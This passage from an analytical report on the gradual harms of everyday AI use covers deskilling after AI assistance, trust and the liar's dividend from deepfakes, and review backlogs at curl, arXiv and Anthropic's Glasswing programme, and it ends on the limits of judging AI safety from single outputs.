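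It is also unclear whether the AI users lost anything. By the final problems, the comparison group had practised on all the earlier ones, while many in the AI group had practised very little, so some of the difference is probably learning that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues accept at least this much, but they think using AI also affected motivation. People who have just seen problems solved in seconds may find ordinary effort slow, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Alternatively, participants may have skipped problems because losing the AI annoyed them and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

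These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the test came immediately afterwards. Studies in schools cover more realistic learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the comparison group in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues add that a version of the assistant designed as a tutor partly avoided this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also reports its own study of millions of interactions with a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. This study wasn't an experiment, but it makes it less likely that the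 laboratory results apply only to paid volunteers.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Skipping practice keeps students from gaining a skill, and it could also weaken skills that experienced professionals already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel), at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

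According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be slight or very serious. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex.

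This study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. The review notes that the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways, that detection may vary with the season, and that detection rates might have been falling anyway. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and only highly experienced doctors, so beginners could fare better or worse. Budzyń and colleagues, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when doctors work without it.

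Other research has not clearly replicated the result. The review's search found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, also observational, as "a reassuring signal". The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because doctors in different hospitals may use the same kind of tool differently. Together they leave open whether AI weakens endoscopists' skill in general.

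Even a real loss of skill would have to be weighed against any increase in detection from using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that higher detection reduces later cancers and deaths, and that AI raised detection in randomised trials, although more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. Suppose that AI raises detection from 28% to 34%, while the same doctors' detection without it falls to 22%. If they use AI for nine patients in ten, the overall rate is 0.9 × 34 + 0.1 × 22 = 32.8%, and patients as a group are better off. If they use it for half, the overall rate is 28%, the same as before AI. In both cases, the patients examined without AI are worse off than before.

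### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often say it has made them more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. The researchers collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours each in their homes and offices. The most common experience users reported was a stronger sense of agency, defined as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

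Some of the gains sound substantial. A woman in Singapore, whom Beacock and colleagues call Charmaine, said AI helped her communicate at work, which led to better pay and more respect from male colleagues. Koh, whose son is autistic, had not known what to ask about support services and could now test whether clinicians were "worth their expertise". If that is accurate, AI increased Koh's epistemic autonomy in Matheson's sense by improving Koh's judgment of whom to rely on. The persistence experiments could not have detected this kind of gain.

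The same users also had worries. Travis, an American who was pleased with what AI did for his data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Lila berated herself for the time she wasted having ChatGPT revise her emails, and said she had come to believe that whatever it produced was better than what she could do. Zagzebski regards attacks on self-trust as attacks on autonomy. Lila's writing may have been as good as ever, but the skill was of little use to her if she no longer trusted it. She also said she had doubted herself all her life, so ChatGPT may have added to her doubt without causing it.

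Felt agency can differ from actual agency for several reasons. A person who feels capable is usually thinking of what she can do with the assistant, which may be far more than she could do alone. Reassurance can raise confidence without improving any skill. People also give AI credit for things that might have happened anyway, such as a promotion. They may keep this impression even after the AI fails them. Rhonda's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, yet she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She may be right, since she also credited it with helping her leave a religious cult, but nobody could verify the percentages.

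People can also have more agency than they feel they have. Someone whose chatbot explains a job advertisement in plain language may get the interview without realizing that the explanation helped.

Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots daily. Most people whom AI had disappointed would have stopped using it and so been left out. The researchers had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some of the gains could be illusory or could come at the expense of long-term capacity. Their study is good evidence of why people keep using AI but weaker evidence of how AI affects them. Its findings are also compatible with Liu and colleagues' experiments, since the same person may be able to do more with an assistant and less without one.

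### A brief dip or a lasting loss

People who lose a familiar tool do worse for a while, even if they haven't lost the skill. In a mainly theoretical paper, Margondai and colleagues distinguish a person's present readiness to decide things for themselves, which can change within minutes, from the underlying competence, which takes weeks to years to fade. A test given immediately after the AI assistant is removed measures both at once.

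Suppose four groups of engineers take fault-finding tests of equal difficulty. One group works without AI throughout, while the other three use it for a year and then lose access. All four groups take a final test a week later, after a short warm-up.

| Group | Before | On the day the assistant goes | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Used AI, brief dip | 70 | 66 | 76 |
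| Used AI, missed learning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Used AI, lasting loss | 70 | 62 | 62 |

All three AI groups do worse than the comparison group on the day the assistant is removed, and the group with the brief dip does worse than the group that missed a year's learning. The size of the immediate gap is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. Evaluators can use the test at the start to tell whether people fell below their earlier level or merely failed to improve, and the last test to tell whether the fall persists. Liu and colleagues had no later test, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. In their second experiment, people who had asked for answers solved 11 percentage points fewer problems at the end than at the start, but the final problems were also harder.

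A lasting loss of skill may still be quick to repair. Margondai and colleagues expect people to relearn a faded skill much faster than they first learned it, as memory research has found for more than a century. Researchers should therefore also measure how much practice it takes to get back to 70. If an engineer needs a fortnight, her loss is real but modest, unless the assistant fails during an emergency and she has no time to relearn the skill.

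For the endoscopists, the most informative evidence would come from randomly assigning some centres to introduce AI later than others, then periodically testing all the doctors without it on the same recorded examinations. Using recordings would rule out differences between patients and put nobody at risk. If detection fell only at centres that had introduced AI, and stayed low after several weeks of working without it, that would be strong evidence of a lasting loss. If detection recovered within a few days, the fall that Budzyń and colleagues found would look more like a temporary effect of adjusting to work without AI.

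## Trust: whether people can tell what to rely on

People who can't check a claim themselves can still do well if they know which sources to rely on. Trust is a willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is what makes the source worth relying on. A reader who stops believing a website full of invented stories has less trust but is better informed. Losing trust is therefore harmful only when people stop relying on trustworthy sources or can no longer tell which sources are trustworthy.

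General suspicion is a poor substitute for being able to tell true stories from false ones. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 news stories someone sees in a year are true. If she believes them all, she makes 50 mistakes. If she rejects a fifth of them at random, she wrongly rejects 190 true stories and still believes 40 false ones, which makes 230 mistakes. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, make the same point about real news, most of which is accurate. But some mistakes do more harm than others, and believing in one fake cancer cure could be worse than doubting a hundred accurate football results.

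Tulin and colleagues separately measure discrimination, which is how well people tell true items from false ones, and bias, which is their tendency to answer "true" or "fake" regardless of the item. Asking people only how much they trust the news measures neither.

### How fakes weaken genuine evidence

Synthetic material can damage trust without deceiving anyone. Once convincing fakes are common, people know that any recording or text might be fake, so genuine ones become weaker evidence. Honest sources then have to do more to be believed, such as keeping original files and finding witnesses, and liars can dismiss real evidence as fake. The synthetic videos that cause this could all be harmless, such as clips of dancing cats, so an evaluation that judges each output separately would pass every one.

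Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight a genuine video loses when convincing fakes are possible. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a minister took a bribe. If he did, there is a 10% chance that a genuine video of it appears. Whether or not he did, there is a chance *f* that somebody posts a convincing fake. A video is therefore (0.10 + *f*)/*f* times as likely to appear if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the viewer should multiply her odds by that ratio. If *f* is 1%, the ratio is 0.11/0.01 = 11, so the odds become 11 to 4, or 73%.

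| Chance of a fake (*f*) | Share of such videos that are fake | Ratio | Probability of guilt after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 101 | 96% |
| 1% | 33% | 11 | 73% |
| 5% | 71% | 3 | 43% |

The viewer could be watching the same genuine video in every row. If fakes really are as common as in the last row, 43% is the right answer, and the harm is that she can't tell genuine videos from fake ones. If fakes are as rare as in the first row but she believes they are as common as in the last, the harm is that she has stopped relying on evidence she should trust.

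It is unclear what share of content people should assume is fake. The deepfake expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. That is one expert's estimate, and an internet-wide figure is little help in estimating how many videos of ministers taking bribes are fake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation to assess digital signatures that show where a recording came from. Suppose 80% of genuine videos carried a signature that nobody could forge. A signed video would be almost conclusive, but an unsigned one would be weaker evidence than before. With *f* at 1%, its ratio would fall from 11 to 0.03/0.01 = 3, as low as in the last row of the table. The paper describes this as a penalty for not signing. A broadcaster can easily avoid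 it, but a villager who films soldiers on an old phone may not be able to.

*When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that journalists already find footage harder to verify because of AI fakes, although they also blame shrinking access to footage.

### The liar's dividend

Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. For example, a military commander on trial might claim that a real recording of him giving an unlawful order was made with a cloned voice. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that this claim can help him during the proceedings even if it doesn't ultimately persuade the judges.

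*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how supporters of the army in Sudan's war claimed that the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces was dead and that all evidence he was alive was fake. In one survey, 47% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him distrusted it or were unsure. Some rumours blamed AI, but others claimed he had a twin. Many people also wanted him dead, so AI may have been more of an excuse to doubt the video than the reason they doubted it.

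Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such excuses work. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support over saying nothing, in standard deviations.

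| False claim | After a text report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.17 | No clear gain in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are behind this | 0.21 | No clear gain in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

The politician's gains in support after text reports are large for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Trust in the media was no lower after the claims than when the politician said nothing.

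It is less clear that modern fakes contribute much to these gains. The remaining experiment compared the claim about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 advantage over the plain denial could have been due to chance. Schiff and colleagues conclude that lying politicians today may gain no more than those in the past, who could also deny things, or that awareness of fakes may now make plain denials work better too. Their experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

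The results for video are reassuring, but people could not easily make realistic fake videos in 2022. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the one that found a gain for video. That experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalty may have been unusually strong.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a politician can benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real clip of an American politician slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when the politician called the video a deepfake than when the politician apologised.

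A politician who apologizes accepts that the video is real, so part of this gap may be damage from confessing. A stronger belief that the video was fake accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing, so their result doesn't contradict the mostly empty video column in the table.

### Warnings, labels and exposure

Liars benefit if people already doubt what they see, and warnings about AI can increase that doubt. In November 2023, Tulin and colleagues studied 897 Canadian adults and showed some of them a two-minute video about how people can use AI to make political disinformation. All participants then judged eight news items, half of them genuine. Those who had seen the warning had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than those who had seen no video, and the increase was not limited to fake items. The warning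 did not make participants better at telling genuine items from fake ones, which they did barely better than chance with or without it. This is modest evidence of harm, because a separate measure of bias showed no clear difference between the groups.

Openly labelled AI videos may have a similar effect. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people either videos clearly labelled as AI-generated or videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen AI videos first doubted the authenticity of the later videos more and were less confident in their own judgements. The study was small, though, and doubts that arise during one sitting may not last.

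A much larger experiment found that people can trust a good source less and still rely on it more. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave a quiz to 17,199 readers of the respected German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025. About half had to identify AI-generated images, and the rest had to say where photographs were taken. The AI quiz was so hard that readers got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

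The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news outlets and social media platforms, including the newspaper, by about 0.05. But among readers the researchers could track, those who took the quiz visited the newspaper's site about 2.5% more over the next three days. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

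Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every outlet less reliable, but an outlet that is good at checking images loses less reliability than its rivals, so readers who want accurate news have more reason to use it. This is a sensible response to worse information, though it would have looked like damage in a survey of trust alone. However, 94% of participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and people without a source they trust might react differently. The newspaper also employs one of the researchers. A follow-up survey with a different sample in February 2026 found no difference in concern about misinformation, so the alarm may wear off.

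Some readers hardly react to AI images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (*AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, 2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from.

Labels on AI content indicate where an image came from, not whether the claim beside it is true, so they are a limited guide to what to rely on. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, but also made them less likely to believe true claims with such images and more likely to fall for misleading posts with unlabelled human-made images. Warnings on disputed stories can have a similar side effect. When only some items carry a warning, the others seem more credible,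 which *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes as the implied truth effect.

Labels can also penalise people for being honest about using AI, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less as a result.

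Teaching people what to look for may work better than warning them. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that well-designed lessons made people better at spotting AI-generated images and no worse at recognising real ones. Learning about fakes therefore does not have to cause the doubt that Tulin and colleagues found, although the lessons may need frequent updates as image generators improve.

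### What falling trust can't show

The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 Digital News Report. Only 37% trusted the news, and trust had fallen in 29 of the markets, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

This trend doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Politicians' attacks on the press or worse journalism could produce the same figures, and if journalism got worse, people would be right to trust it less. Trust was also already low before recent AI. In February 2021, only 28% of the Americans in Schiff and colleagues' comparison group said they trusted the media. Trust did not fall in 19 of the 48 markets, even though people can make convincing fakes almost anywhere.

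To attribute part of the fall in trust to AI, researchers would need to include a comparison group that had encountered fewer fakes and test whether people in each group could still recognise reliable news.

### Is the fear overblown?

Some researchers think the danger of AI misinformation is exaggerated. According to Tulin and colleagues, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that AI was unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation. Schiff and colleagues describe a related view that fake news has only minimal effects, because it makes up a small part of what people read, reaches mainly strong partisans, and competes with everything else they hear. If few people want fake news, making it cheaper to produce won't change much.

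The prediction about quantity now looks too strong, since Tulin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI had increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz also suggests that the quality of fake images is no longer much of an obstacle. But neither finding refutes the argument about minimal effects, because neither shows that the fakes changed anyone's mind.

A better reply is that fakes can do harm without persuading anyone. The viewer in the Bayesian example never believes a fake, but she still ends up unsure about a genuine video. Tulin and colleagues likewise argue that being aware of what AI can do makes people more sceptical of news, regardless of how much disinformation AI produces.

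Sceptics can also use this reply, because the doubt in Tulin and colleagues' experiment came from a warning about fakes. If fakes are rarer than people think, alarming reports about them may do more damage than the fakes themselves, and people who exaggerate the danger are helping liars. Tulin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Where most news is accurate, helping people recognise reliable reports could therefore prevent more mistakes than another warning would.

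## Attention: when acceptable material exceeds the capacity to read it

Even readers who can recognise a reliable report need time to read it. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information "consumes the attention of its recipients", so attention becomes scarcer as information grows more plentiful. An AI model may need a few minutes to write a report that takes an expert a day to check, and the expert loses that day even if the report is correct.

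"Attention" can mean a person's capacity to concentrate, or a community's limited capacity to read, review and respond. Even a team with excellent concentration will fall behind if work arrives faster than they can do it. The evidence about the community's capacity is much better, partly because queues leave records.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a piece of software can assess 10 bug reports a week, and every report they receive is accurate and worth having. If *a* reports arrive each week and the team can assess *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* reports per week when *a* is larger than *c*. The table assumes that the team starts with no backlog and works through reports in order.

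| Reports arriving per week | Unfinished after a year | Time to finish a report that arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 4 | Half a week |
| 11 | 52 | 5 weeks |
| 12 | 104 | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 520 | A year |

With 12 reports arriving each week, the backlog reaches 208 after two years and 312 after three. It will keep growing unless the team grows, discards reports or discourages people from sending them. An output-level evaluation would pass all 624 of the first year's reports, and nobody who sent one did anything wrong.

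Backlogs start to grow a little before arrivals exceed capacity. If reports arrive at random times and vary in how much work they need, the standard formula for the average number of unfinished reports is *a*/(*c* − *a*), where *a* is the average number of arrivals per week and *c* is the weekly capacity. With a capacity of 10 reports a week, the average backlog is 4 when 8 arrive each week and 9 when 9 arrive.

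The team could assess the most serious reports first, but it has to look at all the reports to rank them. If a first look takes a tenth as long as a full assessment, looking at 20 reports a week takes the time of two assessments, and looking at 100 would leave no time for full assessments.

### Security reports

Something close to this has happened to curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team. By May 2026 the team was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), that about ten arrived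 each day during one stretch in October.

At first many of the AI-written reports were junk, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. But in April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and more of the others pointed to ordinary bugs. Stenberg still expected the overload to get worse. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

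A valid report is harder to reject than an invalid one. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to register a real one in the public catalogue of software flaws, somebody else can. He describes all the key maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. That risk is a spillover because it falls on curl's users, most of whom have never sent it a report.

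The same imbalance appears on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software vulnerabilities with its models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers.

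The number of fixes is probably higher than 217. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the ones marked "fixed" in the ledger. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded Anthropic's earlier figures, so the counts can be compared over time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
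|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled. Some of the unpatched flaws reflect normal delay, since a flaw reported in late October might well be unpatched in early November even if the maintainers had no other work. The backlog is therefore growing, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from a shortage of attention.

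Anthropic has its own review queue. By November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". It has also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review, in some cases because they asked for everything, which leaves the checking to the maintainers.

Not all of these reports are useful, either. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real flaws, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that were public by early November, curl had rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming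 Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic. It treats the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own.

The reports also do a lot of good, because they help developers fix flaws that attackers could use AI to find. A developer of the networking program HAProxy, commenting on *High-Quality Chaos*, said the current reports come from a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer once developers had cleared it. If so, the overload is temporary and will leave software safer. Stenberg is less hopeful about curl, because its options combine in an almost infinite number of ways and AI models keep finding odd combinations that hardly anyone would use.

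### Scientific papers

Scientists share papers on arXiv, usually before peer review, and the repository depends on volunteer moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast most people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. From 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a "stopgap".

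The overload at arXiv is a less clear example than a queue of accurate bug reports, because many of the papers are poor. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv as saying that many submissions don't meet its standards, and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, as blaming a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. But some of the papers arXiv complains about could pass an individual check. It has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", and more researchers splitting one study into several articles. Each article may be correct, and a moderator who sees only one may have no reason to reject it. Dietterich says that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result, so the overload also delays authors who never used AI.

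Total submissions did not fall under the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce that many, so a limit per person can't do much if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two. The total might have been even higher without the cap, and one month of data is too little to tell.

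Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. A productive laboratory may have five good papers in a month, and rejected submissions count towards its limit. This is a real drawback, but moderators' time also limited the flow before the cap, by making everyone wait. The cap shifts more of the burden to people who submit a lot, which seems fairer if Dietterich is right about who causes the overload, and less fair if most of those people are simply working faster.

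### When volume does little damage

A large volume of AI material doesn't always take up much attention. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, yet such tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Anyone who looked only at uploads would greatly overestimate how much AI music people hear.

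Deezer detects AI tracks automatically and has kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations. This may explain part of their low share of streams, though most tracks by unknown human musicians presumably get few listeners too. Deezer can filter at this scale because software can check whether a track is AI-generated without anyone listening to it. ArXiv can't do the same, because it allows researchers to use AI and its moderators have to judge whether a paper is any good.

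The filtering isn't complete. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, while 74% of streaming users surveyed think they have none. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 31% have such tracks without realising it. These tracks could still make up a small share of streams, since one in a playlist of hundreds is enough to count. Having them unknowingly may matter to people who want to support human musicians, but it doesn't show that they have lost attention, because they would have been listening to something anyway.

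### Clicks and concentration

AI can also reduce how much people read. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of the visits where one appeared.

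Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others, and a person who asks a simple question may not have clicked on anything even without a summary. The difference Pew found therefore doesn't measure how many clicks the summaries prevented. Google could measure that by switching summaries off for a random sample of searches.

Fewer clicks could be good for readers and bad for the sites they no longer visit. Someone who wants to know when a museum opens saves a minute, but the site that published the hours loses a visitor and, if it depends on advertising, some income. If enough such sites closed, later summaries would have less to draw on, and everyone who relied on them would be worse off. Click counts alone can't establish whether this is happening, because we would also need evidence that sites are publishing less.

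The evidence that AI use weakens people's ability to concentrate is thin. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues measured the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Signals from different parts of the brain were least strongly linked in the ChatGPT group. These people may have been less engaged, or the task may just have been easier. The study did not test how long they could concentrate on something else afterwards. The persistence experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to testing this, but someone who skips a fraction problem may still be able to concentrate.

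Overload can take up a person's time. In the post that Willison quotes, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours. But a heavier workload is different from a reduced ability to concentrate, and he might concentrate as well as ever if the reports stopped.

### Filters and summaries

AI can speed up reviewing as well as producing, so the net effect depends on how much it speeds up each. Suppose the volunteers in the queue example used to receive 8 reports a week and could assess 10, and AI doubles the number of reports to 16. If AI also helps them assess 15 a week, they go from keeping up to falling behind by one report a week. If it helps them assess 20, the typical time from a report's arrival to its completion will be half what it was before AI.

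So far, AI seems to have sped up finding software flaws more than dealing with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. People were still the bottleneck in checking what the models found. That could change if models became reliable enough to confirm and fix flaws with little supervision.

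Under Simon's test, such systems relieve people's attention only if they absorb more information than they put out. An assistant passes if it condenses fifty pages into one accurate page and fails if it expands three sentences into a page, even if the recipient's assistant shrinks the page back. Stenberg complains in *Daniel's week* about contributors who send long AI-generated explanations of changes they may not understand themselves, so curl's maintainers have to work out the changes for them.

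A filter will also make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what reviewers would have done without it. Suppose a filter wrongly discards 5% of serious reports. It would hurt a team that already reads everything on time, but it could greatly help a team so overloaded that it misses half of the serious reports. But if hundreds of projects used the same filter, they might all discard reports of the same flaw.

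## What tests of single outputs can and cannot show

A reviewer could have read every accurate bug report sent to curl's security team and objected to none of them, even as the team fell behind. Yet good scores on output-level evaluations are a large part of the safety evidence that developers publish about their systems, so it matters what those scores can show.

### From safe outputs to safe use

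Someone who concludes from a good score that an assistant is safe to use every day for years is relying on an argument like this:

1. The outputs that evaluators sampled were acceptable.
2. An AI system harms people only through unacceptable outputs.
3. Therefore the system is safe in sustained use.

Even for ordinary harms, the argument works only if the sample resembles what users will receive. Suppose evaluators check 1,000 of an assistant's answers at random and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are bad, which still allows up to about 20 bad ones among the engineer's seven thousand. But test prompts are rarely a random sample of what users ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage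 points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Better sampling would help with that problem, but harm doesn't come only through unacceptable outputs. Suppose two engineers ask the same questions for a year and get the same answers, word for word. One tries to find each fault before she asks, while the other doesn't and loses the skill. Because the outputs are identical, no test of them could show which engineer is worse off. Likewise, the ten employers' hiring systems had the same error rate whether or not the employers shared a system, but sharing one shut out 100,000 good applicants per million.

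A defender of the argument could make the claim true by defining any answer that contributes to a harm as unacceptable, but evaluators could then no longer judge an answer just by reading it. They would also have to know what else the engineer asked that year, whether she tried herself before asking, and whether she will need the skill.

The assistant may well be safe even though the argument fails. The tests still show how often a model gives dangerous instructions under the tested conditions, and whether a new version does so more often than the old one.

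Tests of single outputs can provide some evidence about diffuse harm if graders score each output on a scale and average the scores. One slightly overconfident answer is unremarkable, but if an assistant's stated confidence averages 90% across 10,000 answers and only 85% of them are right, the assistant is overconfident on average. That would identify a possible cause of harm, though it wouldn't show that users had become overconfident too.

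### The Trajectory Neglect Thesis

Li and colleagues also warn against inferring safe use from safe outputs. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on histories of AI use because safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They add that testing multi-turn conversations doesn't solve the problem if graders label only the final answer.

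They say this neglect arises because slow changes are less noticeable, hard to trace to a cause and hard to measure. People can easily picture a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but a gradual change in habits has no single moment that attracts similar attention. Its cause is also hard to establish. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both. To measure such a change, researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, whereas a test for dangerous answers usually has a clear target and a repeatable score.

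Li and colleagues use social media to show why sequences matter. Every post in a feed may be permissible while the feed as a whole shows someone a persistently narrow range of views. In one study they cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. In another, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest.

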